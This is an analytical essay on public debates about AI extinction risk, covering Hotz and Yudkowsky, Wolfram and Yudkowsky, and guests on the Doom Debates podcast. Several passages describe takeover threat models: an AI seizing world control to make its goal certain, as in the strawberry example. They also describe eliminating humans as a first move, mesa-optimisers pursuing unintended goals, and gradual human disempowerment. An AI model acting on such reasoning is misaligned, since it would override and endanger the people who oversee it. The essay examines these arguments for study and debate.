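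Hotz nevertheless needed a much stronger claim than the one he defended. AIs that fail to cooperate in a single round with no communication might still cooperate if they meet repeatedly, watch each other and exchange things a little at a time, so that none gains much by cheating at any step. People constantly cooperate this way without proving theorems about each other. Hotz had conceded to Leahy that agreements can work in groups of up to about 150 people, and ten superintelligences would be a much smaller group. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* also argues that AIs could negotiate better than people do even if perfectly secure pacts were impossible.

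Hotz also argued that if an AI could be certain of another AI's intentions, it would have solved alignment. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could solve alignment, which he considered difficult for people but not impossible. Hotz then asked whether people would be fine if alignment had no solution. Yudkowsky said that would be a very strange universe and that we don't live in it, while Hotz thought we probably do. Hotz's question has some merit, because an AI that could not align its successors would have a reason to avoid building them. Earlier in the debate, Yudkowsky had considered a milder version of this scenario, in which AIs too weak to rewrite themselves safely try to solve alignment for their own sake, but he thought it unlikely.

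### Would people be safe if the AIs fought?

If Hotz was right that superintelligences would never learn to trust one another, people would share the planet with several far more powerful minds at war. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* observes that a failure to cooperate with each other would not make the AIs friendly to humans, and Patel asked why this would save humanity.

One of Hotz's two answers was that people would have AIs of their own. When Yudkowsky described how an AI might use human atoms for something else, Hotz said he would fight back with the help of other people and AI. This works if those AIs are strong enough and loyal, but making them loyal is the alignment problem. Nothing stops disloyal AIs from changing sides, and the smarter parties to a war are more likely to use the weaker ones than to be used by them.

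Hotz also answered that people would not be worth attacking. An AI in search of matter would take Jupiter first, he said, because Jupiter can't resist. He added that if he were a superintelligence, wiping out humans would not be his first move. Yudkowsky thought it would be the obvious first move, because people can build more superintelligences. A war among AIs would increase this danger, because each side would want to prevent its enemies from gaining an ally. The chip factories and laboratories that produce new AIs would be among the most valuable targets on Earth.

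Hotz's actual fear was that AI would give people everything they ever wanted, which left Yudkowsky briefly speechless. Hotz also said that AIs might come back for humans once they had taken the other planets and built a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines that collects the Sun's entire output. But a Dyson sphere that caught all the sunlight would itself kill people by freezing Earth, unless its builders deliberately left a gap for them.

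When Patel asked why the AIs would not kill him after finishing the sphere, Hotz said that it would all happen slowly and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky replied that this is not how exponentials work. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶, which is 44 doublings more. If energy use doubled every two years, like the economy Hotz looked forward to, the machines would need the Sun's entire output in 88 years, within the lifetimes of some children born in the year of the debate.

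## Can a machine want something, and can we predict what it will do? Wolfram and Yudkowsky

Hotz and Yudkowsky both assumed that a superintelligence would want something, and argued about when it would arrive and whom it would fight. Stephen Wolfram questioned that assumption. In the long conversation with Yudkowsky that Machine Learning Street Talk released in November 2024, he asked what it means for a machine to want anything. He had also been developing a theory since the 1980s of why people often can't predict what a machine will do.

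### Programs that nobody can outrun

For some systems, a formula leads straight to the answer. Suppose that a planet circles its star once every 300 days. After t days it has moved through an angle of

360° × t / 300.

After a million days it has completed 3,333 orbits and a third of another, so it is 120 degrees past its starting point. We can calculate this without following it through the million days. In *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, Pollack also uses two-body motion as an example of a system that a simplifying formula can predict.

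Rule 30, one of the tiny programs that Wolfram made famous, behaves differently. It starts with a row of black and white cells and produces a new row below it. The colour of each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly overhead and that cell's left and right neighbours. The new cell is black if exactly one of the three is black, or if the middle and right cells are black and the left one is white. Otherwise it is white. Starting from a single black cell, the first five steps look like this:

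```
start    .....#.....
step 1   ....###....
step 2   ...##..#...
step 3   ..##.####..
step 4   .##..#...#.
step 5   ##.####.###
```

The middle column starts black, black, white, black, black, black, and continues without settling into any obvious pattern. Wolfram thinks the only way to learn the colour of the middle cell after a million steps is to work through the steps. He calls this computational irreducibility.

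Some features of the pattern are still easy to predict. From step 2 on, every row begins with two black cells and a white one, and the fourth cell is white on even steps and black on odd ones. Anyone can prove this from the rule and so predict that the fourth cell will be white after a million steps. Wolfram calls such features "pockets of computational reducibility", and he believes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them.

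In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History* (2023), an essay published the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Wolfram explains why there is no general shortcut for predicting a system's behaviour. According to his principle of computational equivalence, all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equivalent computations. These systems include brains, computers, the weather and some very small programs. A predictor would have to be more sophisticated than a system to jump ahead of it, so a predictor that is only its equal has to go through the same steps.

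The principle is about what a system could compute with enough time and memory, not how fast it works or what anyone has set it up to do. A phone and a datacentre are equivalent in this sense. So are a thunderstorm and a chess program, although only the program can play chess. The principle therefore doesn't rule out machines surpassing people in the ways that matter to Yudkowsky.

### A warning and a reassurance

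In his essay, Wolfram warned, as a doom proponent might, that no theorem could guarantee an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word. He reasoned that an AI that uses the full power of computation is computationally irreducible, so it can always surprise its makers. They could make it predictable only by giving up some of that power.

He expected the same trouble with an "AI constitution", a set of principles that people might write for AIs to follow. People could not foresee all its consequences, however carefully they drafted it. They amend laws that have bad results, but AIs that ran the world strictly by their constitution would have no way of recognising a bad result as a mistake.

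Wolfram was calmer than Yudkowsky about AI being unpredictable because he thought people had lived with something similar before. Nobody can control the weather or predict it far ahead, yet civilisation copes. He imagined a "civilization of AIs" operating alongside people in much the same way, with an occasional AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. He acknowledged that the comparison is weak because AI is new, whereas people have evolved alongside nature for billions of years.

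Wolfram offered the reassurance that no single "apex intelligence" could be the best at everything. He wrote that for any achievement, some other possible program exceeds it. For example, for any limit on running time, some program runs longer than the limit and then stops. He concluded that there would eventually be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner.

This conclusion doesn't follow. The better program exists in the mathematical sense, as one of all possible programs, but perhaps nobody will ever find it or build a computer to run it. An AI also doesn't need to be the best at everything to dominate. Bats navigate better in the dark than people do, and dogs have a better sense of smell, but people decide what happens to both. Even if Wolfram was right about the ecosystem, its AIs might leave no room for humans, as Yudkowsky had told Hotz.

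Wolfram wrote that the ecosystem might emerge only in the long term, and that concentrating AI in a few systems was a danger in the meantime. He also worried that AIs might pick up a "drive to win" from people, who are the product of a long evolutionary struggle, and use it against them.

In *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (April 2024), Mangu-Ward asked Wolfram whether people were too panicked about AI or not panicked enough. He said it depended on which people. Some people he talked to were convinced that AIs would "eat us all", and others thought AIs were too stupid to do anything interesting.

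### The first hour and a half

Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter list shows that Wolfram and Yudkowsky were slow to reach the question of extinction, but they got to irreducibility as a limit on intelligence in under seven minutes. If parts of the world are irreducible, neither a person nor a superintelligence can predict what they will do without working through every step.

Wolfram also doubted that minds could be ranked on a "single index of smart". He said he had never believed in g, psychologists' measure of general intelligence, because he was good at some things and knew he was bad at others. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, an essay by a listener who disagreed with him, quotes this exchange from the transcript. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the argument for doom doesn't need such an index, since an AI needs only some dangerous abilities.

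About twenty minutes in, they turned to whether it would matter if another species succeeded humanity, and then to consciousness and value. Yudkowsky said that the universe "gets a little darker every time a bullet gets fired into somebody's head", even though the atoms carry on as before. Wolfram replied, "Viscerally, I agree with you. Scientifically, I have a bit of a hard time." He thought Yudkowsky was treating certain human attributes as sacred. He said that ethics "is not a scientific field" and that he could imagine people who would get rid of humans for the good of the planet.

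Wolfram may be right that science cannot prove that human extinction would be bad, but Yudkowsky didn't need such a proof. Most people want to live, and whether AI threatens their lives is a factual question. The commenter under *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories* similarly argued that policymakers take people's preferences as given and ask how to satisfy them, so they don't have to solve ethics first.

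If each death makes the universe darker, it matters a great deal whether the machines that replace people are conscious. Wolfram thought it reasonable to infer that other humans are conscious because they are built like him. He asked whether only something with exactly the design of a human brain could be conscious. Yudkowsky said he didn't hold that view, and Wolfram asked where the boundary was.

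Wolfram described himself as "big on immortality" and was surprised that nobody had yet made cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, work. He then imagined a person whose thread of consciousness gradually moves into a backup AI until the brain fails and only the AI is left, and asked whether Yudkowsky would consider this "fun-preserving" or "fun-destroying". The listener's essay points out that Wolfram discussed freezing as an engineering problem but asked only how Yudkowsky would feel about the digital copy, as though nobody could find out whether the person had survived.

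Wolfram and Yudkowsky went on to discuss mathematical truth, quantum mechanics and how an AI might perceive the physical world. Wolfram argued that people partly construct their idea of space, and that a mind a million times faster might have a completely alien physics that was just as valid. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener with a special interest in physics agreed, but thought Wolfram had missed an obvious consequence of his own claim that the AI would still look to us as if it were following our physics. The listener argued that people could therefore work out whether the AI will kill them in their own terms, without considering how it sees space.

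### What does "wanting" add?

Wolfram and Yudkowsky turned to AI motivation after about an hour and a half. Wolfram suspected that people who say a machine wants something are projecting human feelings onto it. He had similarly written in his 2023 essay that people might attribute intentions to nature "in a kind of animistic way", although nature is only following its rules. In an earlier interview with Fridman, *Cellular Automata, Computation, and Physics*, he had called notions of purpose "a kind of philosophical quagmire".

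His objection can be set out in three steps:

1. An AI's behaviour results entirely from its mechanism, meaning the numbers in its network and the arithmetic that a computer performs on them.
2. A full account of the mechanism explains everything the AI does.
3. So "it wants to do this" either repeats part of that account in vaguer words or adds a human feeling for which there is no evidence.

Yudkowsky replies with an example from chess. People can predict that a program far better than they are will win, but they can't predict its exact moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. He had made the general point about superior minds on Bankless, as *Full Transcript* records: "It doesn't mean you can predict no facts about it."

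The chess world has a formula for such predictions. Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 800 points, the formula gives 1 / 1.01, or about 99 percent. It uses no information about how either player thinks or what moves they will make. Someone who knew every number inside a chess program but did not know it was trying to win would find the result much harder to predict.

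This answers the third step of Wolfram's objection. "The program wants to win" is a useful summary even if the program feels nothing, because it helps people predict what will happen when somebody interferes. A rock rolling downhill reaches the bottom unless a wall stops it, whereas a chess program finds another attack if its opponent blocks the first. In this sense, a system steers towards an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. People can test for this without knowing anything about consciousness, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require any other kind of wanting.

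Chess is a favourable case for Yudkowsky, though, because a chess program has a known goal, chosen by its makers, and a rating based on a long record of games. On his account, nobody chose a superintelligence's hidden goals, and it has no record. An observer who doesn't know its goal can predict only what it would do whatever its goal was. Yudkowsky therefore has to rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals favour gaining power, which the chess example does not establish.

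*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms* gives a different defence of describing minds in terms of wants. People constantly predict one another by asking "What would I do?" in the other person's place, and they are right often enough to rely on the method. The essay concludes that theories about minds can be as objective as theories about matter. The argument is reasonable for humans but less helpful for AI. The essay concedes that a superintelligence is nothing like a copy of us, so we cannot learn what it values by imagining ourselves in its place.

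Wolfram eventually accepted much of Yudkowsky's answer. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, he stopped asking whether "wanting" was too human a word and began to talk about systems that steer towards goals. He then tried to compare how dangerous different goals would be if a system pursued them hard enough. But he kept returning to what "goal" and "smart" meant, and he never accepted that combining the two leads to human extinction.

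### Goals that nobody chose

A chess program's goal comes from its programmers, so Wolfram and Yudkowsky also had to discuss how an AI could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. Wolfram's most useful contribution was to describe how small accidental quirks of machine learning might lead to unwanted behaviour later. He concluded that an AI would probably end up with at least one subgoal its makers had not intended.

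This fits Wolfram's view of training. According to Natural 20's summary of an interview with him, *Stephen Wolfram told me the universe's source code*, both training and evolution "mine" the computational universe for odd lumps of computation that happen to fit together into something useful. Engineers do not design a neural network's behaviour piece by piece, and a lump selected for what it does during training may have other properties that nobody checked.

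Rule 30 can illustrate the problem. Suppose that a learner sees the starting row and the first three steps, and has to work out the rule. Any rule of this type assigns a colour to each of the eight possible arrangements of three cells. Seven of the eight have come up by then. The eighth, black-white-black, first matters at step 4. Two rules therefore fit everything the learner has seen, Rule 30 and another called Rule 62, and they part company one step later:

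```
Rule 30, step 4   .##..#...#.
Rule 62, step 4   .##.##...#.
```

One more row of data would resolve the ambiguity in this case. But a large AI model has billions of adjustable numbers and will meet endless situations that were not in its training data, so its makers can't remove every ambiguity. Wolfram made the same point in 2023, writing that an AI taught by examples has to extrapolate from them in ways people cannot predict.

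More than three hours into the conversation, they discussed a more worrying version of this, mesa-optimisation. A mesa-optimiser is a system produced by training that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal that training rewarded. Suppose engineers train a robot to leave buildings, and every exit in the training buildings has a green door. A robot that seeks exits and one that seeks green doors will both get full marks. In a building with a green cupboard, the second robot will use the same skill to reach the cupboard instead of the exit.

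The example shows that an unintended goal is possible and could go unnoticed. It doesn't show how often training produces a system that actually pursues a goal rather than one with a collection of habits that fail harmlessly in a new building. A robot that just gets confused there is defective, but it isn't pursuing a goal. Wolfram's quirks could produce either kind of failure, and only a robot that stays skilled while pursuing the wrong goal supports Yudkowsky's argument.

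### Are most goals lethal?

Wolfram accepted that an AI might have an unintended goal, then asked whether a goal picked at random would usually be deadly. His intuition, drawn from mollusc shells, was that if every possible shell shape exists somewhere, each ends up with some role in its environment. By analogy, a world full of AIs with every possible goal might be strange but not fatal.

The mollusc analogy leaves out power. A mollusc with an odd shell can't cover the planet with such shells, and other animals will eat it if the shell protects it poorly. Yudkowsky was worried about a system that nothing else could restrain, and most goals would give such a system no reason to spare people in its way.

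But Yudkowsky also needs a reason to think that people would be in an AI's way. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by a listener who expects AI to kill everyone, still questions why almost every goal would make an AI "go hard enough" to do so. The listener thought a request to build as much manufacturing capacity as possible obviously would, but found it less clear why an AI would do anything drastic if asked to design a safe fusion reactor and not to build it.

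Commenters under the post tried to answer with Yudkowsky's old example of an AI that has to copy a strawberry cell for cell. One argued that the job might take decades of developing new technology and that a nuclear war in the meantime would ruin it, so an AI that wanted to be nearly certain of finishing would do best to take over the world. Another thought that disabling the nuclear weapons would be easier. The first replied that governments would repair or replace them, so the AI would have to guard all the uranium indefinitely, which would already amount to more or less controlling the world.

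Their disagreement comes down to how certain of success the AI tries to be. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of copying the strawberry by ordinary means and a 99 percent chance if it first seizes control. An AI that maximises its chance of success will seize control for the extra 4 percentage points, while one that is satisfied with 95 percent will use ordinary means. Nobody in the exchange explained why training should produce the first kind of AI, and Wolfram had similar doubts. At the end he told Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-the-envelope calculations, because the two had different intuitions.

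### Whom does irreducibility help?

Wolfram returned to computational irreducibility throughout the four-hour discussion. Skeptics can use the idea to argue that even a superintelligence can't plan perfectly. Its plot against humanity may go wrong if it can't foresee what a complicated society will do.

However, a planner that can correct its mistakes needs much less foresight. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and reacts. Irreducibility is a serious obstacle only if the AI has to get everything right in advance, as it might if it tried to kill everyone at the same moment with newly designed bacteria, as in Yudkowsky's scenario on Bankless. It would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that took over gradually.

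In Yudkowsky's view, it is people who have to get everything right in advance, because their first serious failure will be their last. If so, irreducibility makes their position worse, because they can't work out everything an AI will do from its design. They can't rely on tests either, since, as Wolfram wrote, an AI may pass every test and still meet a situation nobody tried.

Yudkowsky can't use irreducibility to prove that alignment is impossible. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. But people can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones designed to make proof easy. Examples range from the fourth cell of Rule 30 to Claude's much larger proofs about software libraries. Nobody has yet stated "will not harm people" precisely enough to prove it about a neural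 network, but irreducibility doesn't rule out that someone will.

Wolfram also observed that nobody can prove a human leader will never do anything crazy, which is a fair objection to anyone who demands certainty from AI. People accept human leaders partly because the leaders will suffer too if things go wrong. An AI in charge of a war or a central bank may have no such stake in the result.

Irreducibility is weakest as an answer to Yudkowsky's central claim, that people can foresee where AI development ends without foreseeing the route. A process can have a predictable outcome even when its details are unpredictable. In an example from Wolfram's own essay, physicists predict the overall behaviour of a gas very well, although nobody can follow all its molecules. Wolfram's term for such a predictable feature is a "pocket of reducibility", and the chess program's victory is one.

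In 2023 Wolfram expected people to find pockets of reducibility in the behaviour of AIs, and thought their predictions might be "closer to psychology or social science than to traditional exact science". Statements about what a system wants are predictions of that kind, so he had already left room for the language he objected to in 2024. Whether human extinction is one of the predictable outcomes remains open. Irreducibility can't rule it out, but Yudkowsky needs other arguments to show that extinction is predictable.

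### Obtuse, or a physicist?

Many listeners who shared Yudkowsky's fears found the conversation exasperating. One commenter under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* complained that Wolfram had not done the reading and so gave Yudkowsky nothing substantial to argue against. Another called Wolfram deliberately obtuse and recalled Yudkowsky protesting, in effect, that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire first. Yudkowsky also objects to the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody would talk about "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

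The complaint is fair about some of the detours. When Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things, Wolfram tended to ask what "bad" was. But his questions about wanting were worth asking, because skeptics often reject the argument for doom by saying that machines don't want anything. Wolfram made Yudkowsky restate his case without the word "want," which made it harder to dismiss.

Some listeners also blamed Yudkowsky. The commenter who called Wolfram obtuse thought Yudkowsky spent too long on contrived examples and failed to persuade people new to his ideas, even someone as impressive as Wolfram.

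Others thought Wolfram and Yudkowsky made progress. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) reports that the two worked hard to understand each other, which pleasantly surprised the blogger, who had expected them to talk past each other. The blogger thought they managed to "find one another by the 4th hour", but that a write-up of about 2,000 words could have covered the useful parts. The physics enthusiast found the opening "incredibly frustrating" but noticed an improvement in the second hour. This listener also found Wolfram more interesting than Richard Ngo, who knew the subject far better when he debated Yudkowsky a few years earlier, because Wolfram pursued the question of where bizarre goals might come from.

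Another listener, who had spent at least ten hours studying Wolfram's ideas, thought Wolfram was reasoning as a physicist. In that framework, there are only systems that model other systems, some better at one thing and some at another, and an observer's speed and capacity determine which concepts are useful. "General intelligence" then sounds odd, and so does any statement about what ought to happen. This explains Wolfram's doubts about a single index of smartness and his trouble with ethics much better than stubbornness does. It also explains why Yudkowsky struggled to get him to consider the matter simply as a human being who might die.

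According to one listener, accelerationists on Twitter declared that Wolfram had destroyed Yudkowsky. The listener doubted that they had watched any of the debate, and had heard Wolfram say in his closing remarks that he "could be convinced" and now understood Yudkowsky's point better.

### What Wolfram has said since

Wolfram also said near the end that he couldn't process much of the discussion in real time. One commenter took this as a sign that he would think it over slowly and might not like where he ended up. The commenter thought that seeing Wolfram's face as he heard some of the arguments for the first time made his future position easier to predict. The commenter gave a 20 percent chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research within eighteen months, a 6 percent chance that he would become more optimistic, and a 74 percent chance that he would stay silent or express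 more non-committal curiosity.

Wolfram's later statements fit the last of these best. *Future Perspectives* lists his May 2025 essay "What If We Had Bigger Brains?", which imagines minds beyond ours. Interviewed by Faggella for *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a “Successor” Exist?*, part of a series about what might come after humanity, he described intelligence as one expression of a vast computational universe that also includes weather systems and geological processes. He had already put minds and weather in the same category before he met Yudkowsky.

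Language models' use of outside tools has made one of Wolfram's arguments less reassuring. In 2023 he argued that ChatGPT's computations were "quite shallow", because data mostly passes through the network once for each piece of text. In his *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he said that language models, like humans, can't run code in their heads and are suited to tasks that people can do more or less immediately. But he added that they can call on outside tools to run code for them, and recommended his own Wolfram Language for this.

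A model that runs programs and uses the results to choose what to run next is no longer limited to shallow computation. Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was not a task that people do immediately. By Wolfram's own reasoning, a model with tools can be computationally irreducible even if the model alone is not, so people can no longer rely on the model's shallowness to predict what it will do.

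The commenter's eighteen months ended in mid-May 2026. On 15 May, a viewer asked Wolfram whether human understanding would become the bottleneck of science once AI produced knowledge faster than people could absorb it. He replied in *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026) that this had already happened in many fields without AI, because scientists could generate far more data than they could understand. His publisher was meanwhile preparing to reissue the 2023 essay as an ebook, and its catalogue lists *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History* (Wolfram, 2026) with a description about the future of work.

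## How does the Doom Debates podcast work, and what has it added?

On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira raises the main subject directly by asking each guest "What's your P(doom)?" while recorded robot voices sing the question. If the answer is below 50 percent, he asks why. By contrast, Wolfram and Yudkowsky talked for an hour and a half before they reached the motives of AI.

In a talk to other video makers, *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), Shapira said the show began after he kept "hate-listening" to podcasts on which people like Marc Andreessen dismissed the danger and the host nodded along. He launched it on 19 June 2024 to make more people aware of the risk and to give society a place to debate it properly. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei didn't reply when he invited them on Twitter, but he hopes the show will become so prominent that the heads of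 AI companies can't ignore an invitation.

Shapira worked alone and unpaid for the first year. Then a viewer sent him one bitcoin, and he hired a producer, Ori Nagel, and built a studio. According to a Doom Debates fundraising page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, viewers had donated over $250,000 by September 2026, including $200,000 from one person. Production costs $150,000 a year, including Nagel's $120,000 salary. Two interns help, and Shapira takes no pay. Advertising and subscriptions bring in only about $10,000 a year.

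The audience is small but growing. In its first two months, the channel gained 640 subscribers and 5,800 hours of watch time. Shapira reported in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* that by August 2026 it had more than 20,000 hours of watch time a month on YouTube and over 10,000 podcast episode downloads. He estimated that the Dwarkesh Podcast had about 25 times as much watching and listening time. In February 2026, Shapira's audience was 96 percent male.

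### Debates, reactions and live shows

The directory Play Podcasts listed 167 episodes in early June 2026. Many are one-on-one debates, though Shapira says each falls somewhere between a debate and an interview, because he has to draw out a guest's position before he can attack it. He prepares for some guests by listening to eight hours or more of their interviews and essays. He and Nagel post invitations on Twitter in the style of trading cards, and about one person in ten accepts.

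In a reaction episode, Shapira plays someone else's interview and pauses it to reply. In August 2024 he expected to make about two reaction or solo episodes a week and one debate every two weeks. He said reactions are easier to produce, don't need anyone's consent, and often let him argue better because he isn't answering in real time. He has reacted to Ben Horowitz's views on nuclear proliferation and to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's claim that AI is a normal technology.

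A reaction sometimes leads to a debate. On 18 September 2024 Shapira criticised a video in which Keith Duggar, a co-host of Machine Learning Street Talk, discussed whether an OpenAI model could reason, and three weeks later Duggar came on the show. The episode notes in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* describe Duggar's P(doom) as surprisingly high, and a chapter 19 minutes in is titled "Liron Concedes on a Point!"

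The live shows include Q&A sessions with callers, news livestreams that run more than two hours, and events such as one at the LessOnline conference in June 2026, where audience members took turns challenging Shapira.

### Does a probability of doom mean anything?

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, refused to answer Shapira's opening question. Chugg was working on a doctorate in statistics and machine learning. Masrani had earned his doctorate in a laboratory that used Bayesian methods, while reading the philosopher Karl Popper at night. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, the transcript of their autumn 2024 debate with Shapira, Chugg says any number he gave would be a gut hunch that changed from day to day. Masrani says he never puts numbers on his beliefs, but would group AI doom with the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

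Shapira is a Bayesian. On this view, a person holds several hypotheses at once, gives each a probability, and shifts the probabilities towards whichever hypotheses best predicted what has happened. The rule for the shift is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

Masrani and Chugg follow Popper, who thought that people learn by guessing how the world works and then trying to prove the guess wrong. A failed test can eliminate a theory, but no number of successful tests makes it certain or, in Popper's view, even probable.

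Chugg accepts probabilities for asteroid impacts, because astronomers have counted asteroids and can calculate their paths, but not for nuclear war, because nobody has a comparable model of geopolitics. Shapira tried to get around this objection by asking whether the next hundred years felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said it felt solid, but when Shapira asked, he said he wouldn't have answered that way on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis. He agreed that he could imagine another such evening in the coming decades, but he still didn't expect the bridge to collapse.

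Masrani was willing to compare dangers but not to put numbers on them. Comparisons can imply numbers, however. Suppose he could win the same prize by betting either that somebody will use a nuclear weapon in war within ten years or that he will draw the one red ball from an urn of a hundred. If he prefers the urn, he is treating the use of a nuclear weapon as less than 1 percent likely. Repeating the choice with different proportions of red balls would narrow the range. Shapira asked a similar question, whether the chance of human extinction within a century was more than one in a million. Masrani answered that numbers are meaningless, which he later softened to "next to meaningless".

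Forecasts of one-off events can also be right or wrong as a group. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to each of a hundred different events, such as a coup in one country and a bank failure in another. None of them will happen again in the same way, but if about twenty occur, the 20 percent meant something. Shapira therefore has the stronger argument about whether such probabilities mean anything.

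Masrani and Chugg are more convincing when they question how much weight a P(doom) deserves. Nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinctions, and a good record on elections a few months away may not carry over to forecasting a new technology over twenty years. A commenter on the transcript similarly wrote that whether probability is a good tool for the future depends on "whether it's near or far."

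Bayes's rule also doesn't determine a person's starting probability. Robin Hanson puts P(doom) below 1 percent, as Shapira notes in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, while Shapira puts it at about 50 percent. Suppose both see evidence that is four times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Shapira would move from 50 percent to 80, and Hanson, if he started at 1 percent, would move to about 4. Both would have followed the rule, but they would be further apart in percentage points than before. For Hanson to reach 50 percent, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely if doom is coming.

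In practice, many people's numbers are the hunches Chugg described. At Shapira's 2026 talk, one video maker gave a P(doom) of 25 to 30 percent, but thought it would be about 45 if she could hear what AI companies discuss in private. This is inconsistent by Bayesian standards, because if she expects those discussions to raise her estimate to 45, she should raise it now. In March 2026 the economist Noah Smith returned to the show to explain why his P(doom) had, according to Shapira, risen tenfold. Giving a number is useful because it makes such a change visible, but a number that can rise tenfold is a poor basis for a law.

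The three also argued about how engineers use theories. Chugg said that an engineer who launches a satellite relies on general relativity, not on a weighted average of every theory of physics, even though physicists know that relativity fails at very small scales. Masrani added that relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other, so a Bayesian who becomes more confident in one should become less confident in the other, yet a satellite depends on both.

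Shapira replied that he would give a probability of more than 99 percent that the satellite would work. This answers Masrani's puzzle, because "relativity predicts this orbit correctly" and "quantum mechanics describes this solar cell correctly" can both be almost certain, even if the two theories can't both be exactly true everywhere. Chugg then said he doubted that anyone really thinks by assigning probabilities to theories, and Shapira called that a fair criticism. The Popperians also have a point about where theories come from, since someone had to invent relativity before anyone could give it a probability.

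*Is P(doom) meaningful?*, Chugg and Masrani's notes to their own release of the debate, links to slides in which Masrani sets out a further objection from Popper. The claim that every planet moves in an ellipse is more informative than the claim that Mars does, but it is less probable because it can be wrong in more ways. Popper concluded that scientists can't be aiming for probable theories, or they would say as little as possible. A Bayesian can answer that the aim is accurate probabilities, not high ones.

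Shapira had already responded to a more cautious version of the complaint. In late July 2024 Narayanan and his student Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. About a week later, in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira dismissed this as a basic misunderstanding of Bayesian thinking. But a probability can be meaningful and still be unreliable, and Shapira accepts anything from 10 to 90 percent as reasonable. Even 10 percent is alarming enough to justify precautions, but such a wide range is much less helpful for deciding how much a government should give up to be safe.

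Masrani had predicted near the start that nobody would change their mind. The participants planned a second debate about AI itself, and Chugg and Masrani asked listeners in their notes for their "credence" (a Bayesian term for degree of belief) that it would be as much fun as the first.

### A chemist's doubts

Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, debated Shapira for an hour and a half in October 2024. Shapira had discussed Cronin's tweets and how to define AI creativity in an episode a month earlier.

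They spent much of the first half hour on assembly theory, Cronin's way of measuring how complex a molecule is. It counts the fewest steps needed to build something if parts already made can be reused. For example, building the word ABRACADABRA one letter at a time takes ten steps. Reusing ABRA reduces this to seven, because it takes three steps to make ABRA, three to add C, A and D, and one to attach a second ABRA. Cronin argues that objects that need many steps and exist in many copies don't arise by chance, so they are a sign of life or of something life has made.

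Cronin then rejected the threat from AI, arguing that AI lacks abilities that people have. According to the chapter list in MyPodcastData, they discussed agency and intent, the limits of AI creativity, and the complexity of the human brain. On intent, they compared a clock with a machine called RescueBot. A clock runs the same way whatever happens around it, but a rescue robot has to look for another path when its first is blocked, just as a chess program has to look for another plan when its attack fails. Shapira's argument assumes only this kind of intent.

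The brain's complexity is a good reason to think nobody will copy it soon, but a dangerous AI would only have to match what brains achieve. Assembly theory doesn't rule out such an AI. It implies that complicated things need a long history of selection, and a language model has one, because training adjusts billions of numbers step by step and keeps what works. Cronin's doubts about creativity have held up least well. Play Podcasts lists livestreams that Shapira hosted in May 2026 about AI as a "math genius" and about top mathematicians facing irrelevance.

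The debate's last long chapter is called "Superintelligence: Fact or Fiction?", so after more than an hour they were still arguing about whether the superintelligence Shapira feared could exist.

### Would a superintelligence have any use for people?

Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist with a large following on YouTube, accepts that superintelligence is coming but expects it to be benign. He debated Shapira in 2025 and again on 12 May 2026. The second debate, titled "Will AI Kill Everyone, Or Make Everything Awesome?", lasted just over two hours.

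Shapira's basic answer to this kind of optimism is the orthogonality thesis. An optimist can accept it and still argue that machines would do better to cooperate with people, because killing them is risky and wasteful, and trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything. But trade doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can live on what it earns. If a machine can do a person's daily work for a dollar's worth of electricity, nobody who cares only about cost will pay the person more than a dollar. A person who needs ten dollars a day for food and shelter can't survive on that. The optimist therefore needs machines that value people for their own sake, and getting them to do so is the alignment problem.

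David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shares the worry about human usefulness but argues that people could lose their influence gradually, without a hostile AI. Governments now have to listen to citizens to some extent because they depend on them for taxes and soldiers. Companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over the work and the fighting, leaders can ignore the public and stay rich and safe. Each step may look sensible, since a company that keeps its human managers will lose to one that doesn't. In the end, people might have no way to correct a society that had stopped serving them, even if every AI had done exactly what its owner asked.

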